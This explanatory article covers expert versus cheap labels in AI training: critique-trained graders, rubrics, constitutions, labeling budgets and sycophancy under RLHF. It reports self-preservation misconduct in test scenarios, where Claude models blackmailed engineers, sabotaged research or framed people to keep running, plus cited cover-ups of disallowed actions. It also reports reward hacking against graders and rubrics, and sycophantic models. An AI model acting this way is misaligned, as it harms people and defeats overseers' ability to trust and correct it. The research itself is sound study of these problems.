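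In one task, the small open model Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for research on AI alignment and planned the best first experiment. The "expert" in both was a stronger AI model, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Opus 4.5 for the plans. This expert wrote a detailed critique of each output and then gave a score from 0 to 100. The grader started as a copy of the model in training.

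Ye and Benton reported results as the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{score with the method} - \text{starting score}}{\text{best achievable score} - \text{starting score}}$$

The best achievable score was found by training directly on the expert's scores for roughly 100,000 outputs. This raised the average score the expert gave by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. Recovering 80% of the gap on stories therefore means gaining about 31 points.

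| How the developer used the expert | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Only to decide when to stop; the grader got the expert's instructions but no critiques | 8% | 39% |
| To improve the writing model's prompt, with no training | 0% | 25% |
| To write rubrics for the grader | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert assessments | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| To fine-tune the grader on critiques | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

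Fine-tuning, which changes the grader's weights, clearly worked better than changing its instructions. The rubrics helped a lot on stories. On research plans they did no better than the plain instructions, though the difference between 35% and 39% is less than one point on the expert's scale. Haiku 4.5 was a better grader to begin with, and Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may gain less from explicit guidance.

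The rubrics also drew on little expert writing. A strong model drafted each one after reading ten outputs and the expert's and grader's assessments of them. For stories, the researchers had it draft 20 rubrics at a time, tested them against the expert's scores on 800 outputs, and used the best three together. They used most of the roughly 3,000 expert assessments in that run to choose rubrics and check for over-optimization. Rubrics based on more critiques might have done better, but writing a separate rubric for each story topic hardly helped. Showing the grader complete examples of the expert's grading also mostly failed, because the model being trained exploited those graders even faster than the ones with rubrics.

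### Is it the critique or the score?

The expert gave both a critique and a score, so Ye and Benton also removed each in turn. When they trained a grader for stories on the scores alone, training over-optimized against it within 200 steps in every round. The most successful grader, which learned from critiques, had the same amount of data and went 800 steps between updates. A grader trained only on critiques recovered about 80% of the gap, as did one trained on the same amount of data with scores included.

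A likely reason is that the grader has to guess from a score what the expert noticed. If one story scores 70 and another 60, the grader could attribute the difference to length, vocabulary or an incidental detail. A critique identifying a clichéd ending as a flaw rules out most of these guesses. But the graders trained on critiques also wrote out an assessment before giving a score, while the one trained on scores produced a number directly, so reasoning before scoring may have helped by itself.

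The experiment varied the richness of the answer and kept expertise constant, since the same AI model supplied the critiques and the scores. So it can't show whether 5,000 expert critiques would beat 100,000 quick choices by ordinary people.

The results may also apply less well to human experts, because an AI model can write a critique almost as easily as it gives a score, while a person can't. Even the smallest fine-tuning run used 3,000 assessments at the start and 1,500 more at each update. At half an hour each, the first batch alone would take a human expert 1,500 hours. Smaller batches may not work, because fine-tuning on a small number of critiques initially made the grader agree less with the expert.

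The AI expert also defined success, so a full recovery means that the stories matched Opus 4.1's preferences as closely as possible, and a novelist might still dislike them. The study covered two tasks, with only one or two runs of each method. The small number of runs matters less for the gap between 35% and 100% than for smaller differences, because the researchers saw less variation between runs than between methods.

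### Experts write the criteria, AI graders apply them

Rubrics did poorly in that comparison, but people can read them, which is an advantage over a fine-tuned grader. A developer can see what a grader using the rubric is supposed to reward, and another expert can object to a particular line.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used such lists to train models on questions whose answers a computer can't simply mark right or wrong. A language model was given a question and an ideal answer and wrote criteria in four weighted categories. Essential criteria cover critical facts and safety checks, important ones cover key reasoning, optional ones cover style or extra depth, and pitfalls cover common mistakes. An expert can write the ideal answer, correct the criteria, or write them from scratch.

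For the ibuprofen question, a pharmacist's rubric might look like this:

| Category | Criterion | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | Warns that ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril and strain the kidneys | 5 |
| Important | Asks about diuretics and kidney disease | 3 |
| Optional | Suggests taking ibuprofen with food | 1 |
| Pitfall | Calls the combination perfectly safe | −4 |

The chatbot's original answer earns 1 point for the advice about food and loses 4 for the false reassurance, for a total of −3. An answer that covers everything earns 9. The pharmacist has already decided which warnings, questions and false claims matter, so the AI grader only has to check whether the text contains them, which takes no knowledge of pharmacology. Splitting the question about TikTok comments into two plain parts seems to have helped crowdworkers in much the same way.

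OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots released in 2025, shows how written criteria let a limited number of experts evaluate many models. For 5,000 health conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, an average of about 185 each. Each criterion adds or subtracts up to 10 points, and the language model GPT-4.1 checks responses against them. Developers can reuse the criteria on every new model for the cost of running the grader, whereas ratings of one model's answers are of little use for evaluating the next model.

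Rubrics can also help when the final answer is easy to check. A reward for the correct answer to a math problem is the same whether the reasoning was sound or two mistakes canceled out. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes one team that used rubrics to penalize bad reasoning steps and another that got better results from combining rubrics with checkable rewards than from either alone.

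### How well do AI graders follow experts' criteria?

Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, tested this on answers about the news. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*. It began with long interviews in which senior experts explained their reasoning as they judged real AI outputs, because people tend to leave things out when asked for abstract principles. The company turned the interviews into written standards, which other experts used to label examples. It then adjusted an AI judge until the judge's labels matched those experts' labels.

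One standard had the judge sort each source in an answer into one of six types, such as scholarly or commercial, and flag state-controlled outlets. For another, on political neutrality, the experts settled on a flowchart that begins with the type of request. A chatbot asked to argue for one side passes if it does so and fails if it refuses. A chatbot asked a question with a false premise has to correct the premise without overcorrecting.

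The table gives the agreement between two experts who used the standards independently, and the AI judge's F1 score against the final expert labels. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the judge misses cases or assigns them to the wrong category.

| Judgment | Agreement between experts (alpha) | AI judge (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| State control | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Neutral or not | 0.72 | 0.86 |
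| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

These are good results for questions as contentious as political neutrality. The two columns use different measures, so the judge's higher numbers don't mean it outperformed the experts. A senior expert also settled every disagreement before the comparison, so the judge was never tested on a case with two defensible answers. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that another equally qualified panel might have set a different target.

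They also had two AI coding agents build judges of source quality without expert help. The expert-guided judge agreed with the experts about which sources were bad at a kappa of 0.79. The unguided judges scored 0.30 and 0.03, even though the weaker one used the same Claude system as the expert-guided judge. But the unguided agents never saw the experts' definition of a bad source, which included categories like state-controlled outlets that an outsider might treat differently. They also had one round of revision and no labeled examples, while the company had repeatedly refined its own judge against about 230 labeled sources. Expert input clearly helped, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the written standards and how much from the labels.

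Success on single criteria also didn't guarantee a good overall score. When the researchers averaged the source scores within each answer, even the expert-guided judge's averages correlated with the experts' at only 0.37. The study also didn't test the judge in training. A judge that works well on ordinary answers may do worse once a model has had thousands of attempts to score well.

### What rubrics leave out

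Under the pharmacist's rubric, an answer that told the user to check with a pharmacist before taking ibuprofen would earn 0 points, although it would keep the user safe. The author of a rubric can't foresee every good answer, and a grader that follows the rubric will treat the unforeseen ones as poor. An expert reading the answers would notice the omission and could add a criterion.

Some knowledge is hard to write down, which may be why written criteria mostly did not help Lin and colleagues imitate their experts. Interviews about concrete examples, like Forum AI's, may partly avoid this problem.

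Choosing the wrong criteria can be worse than having none. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared reward models that predicted how satisfied people would be with AI-generated images. One learned from people's overall scores. Others first predicted up to 12 separate qualities, such as brightness, distortion and whether the image matched the verbs in the request, then combined them into an overall score. The simple model predicted people's judgments better. The extra detail came from AI models instead of people, so it may have been inaccurate or covered qualities that people didn't care about.

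To test whether the choice of qualities mattered, Collins and colleagues made up a definition of a good image that depended on only three of them. A reward model trained on those three qualities did better than one trained on the overall verdict. Adding irrelevant qualities to the right three made little difference, but a reward model trained only on irrelevant ones did far worse. Outside an experiment, developers have to work out for themselves which qualities matter.

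Detailed feedback also takes longer to give. When people compared pairs of images, an overall choice took 53 seconds on average, while judging eight separate qualities took about 186 seconds in total. For most of the eight qualities, the usual answer was "unsure".

### Why rubrics stop working

A rubric can be complete and still lose its value during training. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that Ye and Benton used, has the model write several answers to the same prompt and compares their scores. In its standard form, the strength and direction of the training push on answer $i$ is

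$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's score and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. If all eight answers in a group earn the full 9 points, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing more, however much an expert could still improve the answers. This is called saturation.

Training can go wrong just before that point. Suppose seven answers earn 9 points and the eighth earns 8 because it leaves out the advice about food. Its $A_i$ is −2.65, the same as if it had called the combination perfectly safe and scored −3, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. Once most answers satisfy the rubric, training discourages a missing tip as strongly as a dangerous error. Models can also learn to satisfy only the wording of a criterion, for example by adding a warning so vague that no user would act on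 it.

On the story task, Ye and Benton found that the first set of rubrics helped but later ones added little. By then, the grader was giving nearly everything close to its top score, even with updated rubrics. They think that after a model has trained against a grader for a while, new instructions can no longer change the grader's judgment enough.

Forum AI keeps its test questions secret so that developers can't tailor their models to them. A developer who trains a model on a rubric can't keep it secret in the same way, because every score gives the model some information about the criteria. The main safeguard is to keep having experts judge new outputs without consulting the rubric, and to compare their verdicts with the grader's. Ye and Benton found that measuring this agreement well took about 1,000 expert assessments, though around 100 were enough for a rough check on whether quality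 had started to fall.

### Constitutions

A constitution is the extreme case of the same idea. A few authors write down how a model should behave in general, and AI models apply the text to situations the authors never considered. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model uses a written list of principles to produce both example answers and comparisons for training. More outputs don't require more human judgment, but they do extend the authors' influence, so it matters a great deal who the authors are and what entitles them to write the rules.

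How a developer trains on such a text matters a lot. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a failure in Anthropic's Claude models. In fictional tests, a model with access to a company's email could keep itself running, or advance its assigned goal, by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests.

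To fix this with training on similar cases, the researchers generated thousands of dilemmas and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which Claude did nothing wrong. Training on these lowered the rate only to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF, a kind of reward model, worked even less well. The researchers think this model didn't assess behavior well in such unusual situations.

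They then changed the responses by giving Claude extra instructions while generating the transcripts, for example to be open about its uncertainty and to leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training. In the new transcripts, Claude still refused to misbehave, but now it usually explained why. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

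In an even better dataset, users asked for advice about their own ethical problems, and the AI faced no such dilemmas itself. Claude gave considered answers in line with its constitution. This dataset matched the 1% result with 3 million tokens (pieces of words) instead of 85 million. By far the most important step in making it came after Claude drafted each answer, when it reread the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

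Kutasov and colleagues conclude that models learn more from reasons than from correct behavior alone. Training on the advice dataset also led to better results on a broader set of automated audits, while training on dilemmas like those in the test improved test scores without a matching improvement elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training relied on the newer methods.

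Claude wrote all these training examples, so the study didn't compare human experts with human crowds. It is relevant because it varied how much of the authors' reasoning reached the model. But the instructions that produced better explanations also named specific values, such as honesty and deference to people, so part of the benefit may have come from those values rather than the explanations.

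Training on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about well-behaved AIs, had a smaller effect. It lowered the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, but the tasks in that stage were designed to discourage harmful behavior, so they were unlikely to undo it.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found much less benefit from documents. Researchers trained a model on documents about either aligned or misaligned AIs before its final stages of training. The misaligned documents made its behavior worse in situations close to those they described, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. The choice of documents made no substantial difference on more realistic tests of chat and independent work. The model, the documents and the later training all differed from Anthropic's,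 and any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

Misbehavior also occurs outside fictional tests. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and had tried to cover up disallowed actions. A few authors can write principles for every situation, but that doesn't ensure that a model will always follow them. Developers still need tests that look nothing like the training data, and people who can recognize the bad behavior those tests reveal.

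## How should a budget be split between careful and cheap labels?

A developer can spend a labeling budget on repeated ratings of one item. If two grades of label are available, such as expert judgments and quick choices by crowdworkers or an AI model, the developer also has to decide how much of each to buy.

### Three regimes

Mallen and Belrose tested this choice directly in 2024. They used models far smaller than today's, so the pattern in their results matters more than the exact numbers.

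The tasks were yes-or-no versions of standard language tests, such as whether a proposed ending fits a short passage. The tests' answers served as the accurate labels. The cheap labels came from a 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen-1.5 that had been trained on each task. An accurate label cost 1 unit of an invented currency and a cheap one 0.1, so a budget of 65 could buy 65 accurate labels, 650 cheap ones or a mix. The researchers trained a larger model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on the cheap labels first and then on the accurate ones.

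They tried many splits at each budget, and the table gives the best ones, averaged over three tasks. Mallen and Belrose reported what share of the labels were cheap. If that share is $s$, cheap labels take up this share of the money:

$$\frac{0.1s}{0.1s + (1 - s)}$$

| Budget | Best accuracy | Cheap labels, share of all labels | Cheap labels, share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 100% | 100% |
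| 65 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% | about 47% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% | about 4% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

At a budget of 257, nine in ten labels were cheap, but about half the money went to accurate ones. At a budget of 1,025, almost all the money went to accurate labels.

Mallen and Belrose explain the pattern by how many labels a model needs before more of the same kind stop helping. On a small budget, the developer can't reach that point even with cheap labels, so all the money should go to them. On a medium budget, the developer can buy enough cheap labels to reach it, then use accurate labels to correct errors from the cheap ones. On a large budget, the developer can reach it with accurate labels alone. They call these the quantity-dominant, mixed and quality-dominant regimes.

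The price of the cheap labels made little difference to this pattern, but their accuracy mattered. When a better model supplied the cheap labels, they did well alone, and mixing in careful labels helped less.

The labels serve partly to show the model which task to perform. At a budget of 65, putting two cheaply labeled examples in each prompt raised accuracy from 70% to 75%. Without those examples, accuracy reached 77% at a budget four times as large.

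The budgets leave out the cost of the 8,000 correct answers per task used to train the model that supplied the cheap labels. Those answers would cost more than any budget in the table. Leaving them out is reasonable if the model stands in for crowdworkers who already understand the task, but not if the developer would have to train such a labeler from scratch.

### Why stronger models need fewer labels

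Cheap labels can produce a model more accurate than the labels. In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and called this effect weak-to-strong generalization. Many of the label sets were less than 90% accurate.

This is possible because the strong model has already learned a lot from its first stage of training. Suppose 70% of the labels are right and the mistakes fall at random. The model can't predict random mistakes, so the best it can do is give each correct answer a probability of 70%. If it always picks the answer it considers more likely, it will be right every time. But if the mistakes follow a pattern, such as approving every reassuring answer about medicines, the model can learn the pattern too. On tasks where cheap labels are wrong more often than right, buying more of them makes the model worse.

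Models with more knowledge also need fewer accurate labels. Mallen and Belrose tested this on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Neither 256 nor 1,024 accurate labels reliably drew out the knowledge of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, but they drew out most of the 70-billion-parameter version's. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with ten accurate labels, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepted, so Mallen and Belrose found no budget at which it needed cheap ones. OpenAI had already trained that model to answer questions, so size may not be the only reason it needed so few.

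For a given task and budget, the stronger the model, the more of the budget should go to careful labels. Today's leading models are much stronger than any of these, which suggests that large sets of cheap labels now add little on tasks the model already understands. The argument is weaker when labels have to teach the model something new, since Mallen and Belrose expect their results to hold best where training only brings out what the model already knows.

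### When a mixture doesn't help

A more expensive label isn't necessarily more accurate. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human preference data with AI-generated data at equal cost, using three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It priced a human comparison at \$1.30 and an AI-generated one at 1 to 2 cents.

The AI data brought most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars and then leveled off. For \$400, a developer could buy only about 300 human comparisons, which barely improved most of the models. At \$13,000, human data overtook the best AI result on general helpfulness for two of the three models, but it never did so on summarization.

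The researchers also tried mixtures at \$13,000, with 95% to 99% of the money going to human data. On average, no mixture beat the better of the two sources used alone. AI data was so much cheaper that, on the helpfulness task, 5% of the money bought about 64,000 AI comparisons, while the other 95% bought 9,500 human ones.

This result differs from Mallen and Belrose's partly because the training differed. Their model learned from cheap labels first and accurate ones afterward, so the accurate labels had the final influence. Banerjee and colleagues mixed both kinds in one training run, where one source may have diluted the other. Their human data also consisted largely of quick choices, and one widely used human dataset did much worse than another even after cleaning. The two sources contained different answers as well as different labels, and the models learned to imitate the preferred answers,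 so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who did the judging.

An AI judge scored the results, and this may have favored the AI data. But when two of the researchers checked the judge on 50 comparisons per task, it agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other.

### Sending experts only the doubtful items

If a cheap labeler is right on 80% of items, an expert who checks items at random will spend most of the time confirming correct labels. Developers can avoid some of this waste by sending experts only the items where a model's prediction is uncertain or the cheap labels seem inconsistent.

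After training a model on cheap labels, Mallen and Belrose bought accurate labels for the items where its prediction was closest to 50%. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at a budget of 257, a gain small enough to be due to chance, and made no difference at the two larger budgets.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, looked for inconsistent labels instead:

1. Have an AI model, such as GPT-4o, pick the better answer in every pair.
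2. Train a reward model on these picks and check how strongly its scores support each one.
3. Where the scores strongly contradict a pick, reverse it automatically. Send people the next most doubtful pairs.
4. Retrain the reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, together with the AI picks that the scores supported most clearly. Then check the picks again.

A reward model can contradict its own training labels because it learns the patterns that fit most of them. A label that goes against those patterns is more likely to be a mistake.

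The researchers ran this process on a quarter of each dataset and then had the final reward model label the rest. On Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot answers, human labels on 6% of the pairs raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. On OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries, human labels on 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Per human label, this method improved accuracy 15.9 times as much as random selection on the chatbot data and 5.3 times as much on the Reddit data.

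They also trained a chatbot and a summarizer on the resulting labels. The table shows how often another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated the trained models' outputs better than outputs from before this training.

| Source of labels | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labeling random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people labeling doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
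| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Choosing the right pairs wasn't enough by itself. When each human label counted only once and the doubtful AI picks stayed in the training data, accuracy on the chatbot comparisons hardly changed, ending at 75.8% after five rounds, compared with 87.7% for the full method. The few human corrections had to outweigh a much larger number of mistakes, and removing doubtful picks made that easier.

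Xu and colleagues collected no new labels for this study, however. They took the "human" labels from existing datasets, after using a reward model trained on all of those labels to reverse 25% of them in one dataset and 20% in the other. The reversals were meant to correct mistakes, and training on the reversed labels improved both the chatbot and the summarizer. But the reversals also made the labels easier for a reward model to learn than people's real judgments of difficult pairs would be. A developer starting without labels would have to collect the full set before cleaning it this way. The 6% and 7% figures are therefore optimistic estimates of how much human labeling is needed.

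*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google tested targeted labeling with real experts. The goal was to detect ads that break safety policies. A language model first labeled a large set of ads, and the system grouped similar ads together. The system then sent experts pairs of ads that closely resembled each other but had different labels, one as a violation and the other as harmless. Some of the experts' labels were used for training and the rest for testing, and the process repeated for five or six rounds until the model stopped improving.

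For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on about 100,000 crowd labels. The last four rows of the table show agreement with the experts, measured by kappa.

| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples labeled by experts | about 450 | about 250 |
| Agreement between experts (kappa) | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd labels | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Smaller model (1.8 billion parameters), trained on crowd labels, then on expert labels | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.13, 0.13 |
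| Larger model (3.25 billion parameters), trained on crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Larger model, trained on expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The larger model learned much more from a few hundred expert labels than from 100,000 crowd labels, while the smaller one did about equally well with either. This fits the idea that label quality matters more, relative to quantity, for stronger models. The expert sets were between 220 and 400 times smaller than the crowd set. The 10,000 in the title refers to Google's production systems, which use larger models.

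Two experts rated each training example, for a total of about 900 ratings on the easier task. The expert training set would therefore cost more than the crowd training set only if an expert rating cost more than about 110 times as much as a crowd label.

Krause and Chang found that expert labels reliably beat the crowd's only when the experts agreed at a kappa above 0.8, although the harder task showed a gain at 0.78. High agreement matters more in a small dataset because each label is a larger share of the data. One wrong label among 450 is equivalent to about 222 among 100,000.

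Expertise may not account for the whole improvement. About 40% of the selected ads were violations, but only about 5% of the crowd's were, so 450 ads drawn at random from the crowd's set would have included only about 22 violations. The test ads also came from the selection process, which may have favored the models trained on similar ads. Google could have separated these effects by having experts label random ads or the crowd label the selected ones.

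Selection isn't always worthwhile. It did not help in Ye and Benton's experiments with critiques, and it can raise the price of each label. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found it better to label pairs with similar predicted scores and to spend more of the budget in early rounds. But the annotator was a model, and every label cost the same. People would probably take longer on close pairs and disagree about them more often.

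These methods also miss mistakes that cheap labelers make confidently, as with the ibuprofen answer. Developers should therefore reserve part of the expert budget for items chosen at random.

### Using careful labels to guide cheap ones

Experts' labels can also improve the cheap labels directly. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million comparisons from public sources and kept 26 million to train reward models. People checked some of the first million or so, and AI models did the rest of the labeling.

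In each of the first stage's eight rounds, the researchers trained a reward model on AI labels and tested it on comparisons that people had checked. For each comparison the model got wrong or judged with low confidence, the system searched a pool of unchecked data for up to eight similar ones. AI labelers then judged these, with similar human-labeled examples in their prompts. The researchers thus used the human labels both to find the reward model's weaknesses and to guide the AI labelers in those cases.

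The second stage used no human labor. The system accepted labels that agreed with the best reward model from the first stage and had AI labelers reconsider the others. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked data, served as a further filter.

Without such checks, adding 12 million comparisons did not improve on the reward model the researchers started with. About 290,000 curated comparisons were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion parameters.

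Liu and colleagues also measured how much each part of the first round added to the reward model's average score on standard tests. Filtering the data with AI labelers alone added 0.1 points, which could be due to chance. Human checking added 2.3 points. Giving the AI labelers similar human-labeled examples added less, 0.9 points, but this step can be extended to millions of comparisons at little cost.

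Another experiment varied what the annotators had to work with.

| What annotators could use | Gain over the starting score of 71.0 |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 0.4 |
| Also notes on the task and guidance on how to judge it | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, including search engines, code checks and AI assistants | 3.2 |

The same people worked under all three conditions, so the result separates the effect of guidance and tools from that of expertise much better than comparing experts with crowds does. Each condition used a different set of comparisons, and the researchers had found that these sets could differ by up to 0.6 points in usefulness for training. The advantage of guidance alone is therefore uncertain, but the advantage of the full protocol is too large to be explained by differences between the sets.

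The protocol probably also made people spend longer on each item, which may account for part of the gain. Some of the gain may have come from the AI assistants' knowledge, although the rules prohibited annotators from letting the assistants decide. Either way, a developer that can't afford experts may get better labels by giving its existing raters better tools and more time.

### Finding the right split with a pilot

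The boundaries between the three regimes depend on the task, the model and local prices, so a developer has to find them by experiment:

1. Have experts label a few hundred randomly chosen items and keep these for testing. Have two experts label some of the same items to check that they agree.
2. Collect cheap labels for the same items. Calculate their accuracy and the full cost of each kind of label, including training and supervising the raters.
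3. Train the model on separate items with each kind of label alone, at several budgets, and plot its accuracy against spending.
4. Test at least one mixture at each budget, training on the cheap labels first and the accurate ones afterward.

Suppose a developer wants a model to flag unsafe answers about medicines. A crowd label costs 50 cents and a pharmacist's label costs \$10. The pilot might give these invented results:

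| Training budget | Crowd only | Pharmacists only | Half the money on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$500 | 68% | 59% | 64% |
| \$2,000 | 76% | 70% | 81% |
| \$8,000 | 77% | 84% | 85% |

With \$500, the developer should buy only crowd labels. By \$2,000, more crowd labels bring little improvement but pharmacists' labels still help, so a mixture does best. At \$8,000, the mixture is only one point more accurate than pharmacists' labels alone. With 300 test items, each of these accuracies has a standard error of about 2 points, so that difference could easily be due to chance and the developer could drop the crowd labels.

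Those 300 test items would cost \$3,000, more than some of the training budgets. Google's teams likewise reserved more than a third of their expert-labeled ads for testing. Cheap labels aren't a substitute, because a model tested on them would score higher for repeating their mistakes.

Trying several budgets is important because results from small amounts of data can be misleading. In one of Banerjee and colleagues' summarization experiments, a model's win rate fell from 41% to 20% after training on 230 human comparisons. The win rate passed 41% only at about 6,000 comparisons and reached 53% at 12,000. The results of a \$1,000 pilot would have suggested that human data was harmful.

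The pilot can also show how many accurate labels a cheaper method is worth. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used 500 labels from an existing human dataset to train a small classifier on a language model's internal activity, then used the classifier to label more data. Training on the classifier's labels worked about as well as training on between 1,000 and 2,500 of the human labels.

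If people will mainly correct an AI labeler's mistakes, the labeler's error rate is a starting point for the budget. If the labeler is wrong on 15% of items, people need to review at least 15% of them, and more in practice, because no method finds every mistake. *ACT as Human* (2025) recommends measuring the error rate first and then adding a buffer. In its experiments, a 10% buffer nearly eliminated the remaining loss in the trained models' accuracy on four of six datasets.

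A developer can run the pilot on a small model to save money. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) studied a related choice, how to divide a budget between labels for the imitation stage and labels for reinforcement learning. Many splits came close to the best result, so the exact split may not matter much. Splits that worked well on small models also worked well on large ones. But if the final model is much stronger than the one in the pilot, Mallen and Belrose's results suggest moving some of the money from cheap labels to accurate ones.

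## What happens when a model is trained to please quick raters?

A pilot measures how often raters are right about answers that already exist. But during reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new answers, and it writes more of the kinds that scored well before. If raters mistakenly reward a flaw, the flaw becomes more common, and the developer can no longer use the raters' error rate in the pilot to predict how much damage the flaw will do.

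### How training magnifies a shared error

Raters tend to reward sycophancy, a flaw in which a model tells users what they want to hear even when the users are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out mathematically when training makes sycophancy more common.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model agrees in 20% of its answers and corrects the user in the rest. Raters who compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one pick the agreeing one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that preference corresponds to a reward gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, in favor of agreeing.

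If training applies the usual penalty for straying and finds the ideal solution, the odds of agreeing (the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of correcting) become

$$\text{new odds} = \text{starting odds} \times e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

where $\Delta$ is the reward gap and $\beta$ is the price of straying, so a lower $\beta$ means harder training. This simple version assumes that all agreeing answers earn one reward and all correcting answers another. The table shows how often the model then agrees with the false belief.

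| Training pressure | One rater per comparison | Majority vote of five raters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% |
| Light ($\beta = 1$) | 27% | 35% |
| Heavier ($\beta = 0.2$) | 65% | 92% |
| Very heavy ($\beta = 0.1$) | 94% | 99.8% |

Voting makes the result worse. If five raters each have a 60% chance of picking the agreeing answer, their majority picks it 68% of the time, and the reward gap grows to 0.77. A developer could train on every individual label instead, but extra raters would then only measure the same bias more precisely. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons in their analysis, so collecting more doesn't solve the problem.

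The result also depends on how often the starting model agrees with the false belief. If it did so only once in 1,000 answers, the rate would still be below 1% after the heavier training with one rater per comparison.

Reward models favor agreement with the user on some questions but not others. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the model more sycophantic on the questions where the reward favored agreement and more truthful on the others.

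### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that the company released to ChatGPT users on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of memory, and an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the clicks probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

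Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who spent a lot of time talking to the model for OpenAI said its behavior felt slightly off. None of the launch checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against the users' approval, and it decided to launch the model.

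By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. It said the launch was "the wrong call" and promised to give hands-on testing more weight, test for sycophancy, and block launches over behavioral problems even when A/B tests looked good.

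The A/B tests were a weak check on the new reward because they relied partly on the same thumbs data. A model that has learned to get thumbs-ups will tend to do well on a test that counts them. The testers' conversations with the model gave OpenAI a more independent check.

But OpenAI changed several things at once, so it's impossible to tell from this case how much of the sycophancy came from the clicks. Some of the experts were more concerned about the model's tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. Their unease looks prescient in hindsight, but OpenAI didn't report how often testers feel the same about updates that turn out well, so its value as a warning is unclear.

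### Training on hearts and thumbs

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Meta with the heart reactions that people can leave on the Meta AI chatbot's messages. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with two others, for helpfulness and safety, trained on annotators' feedback. They trained three chatbots identically except for the weight on hearts, and each then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

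| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The most heavily trained chatbot therefore said goodbye to people who weren't leaving, sometimes in every message. Both chatbots trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

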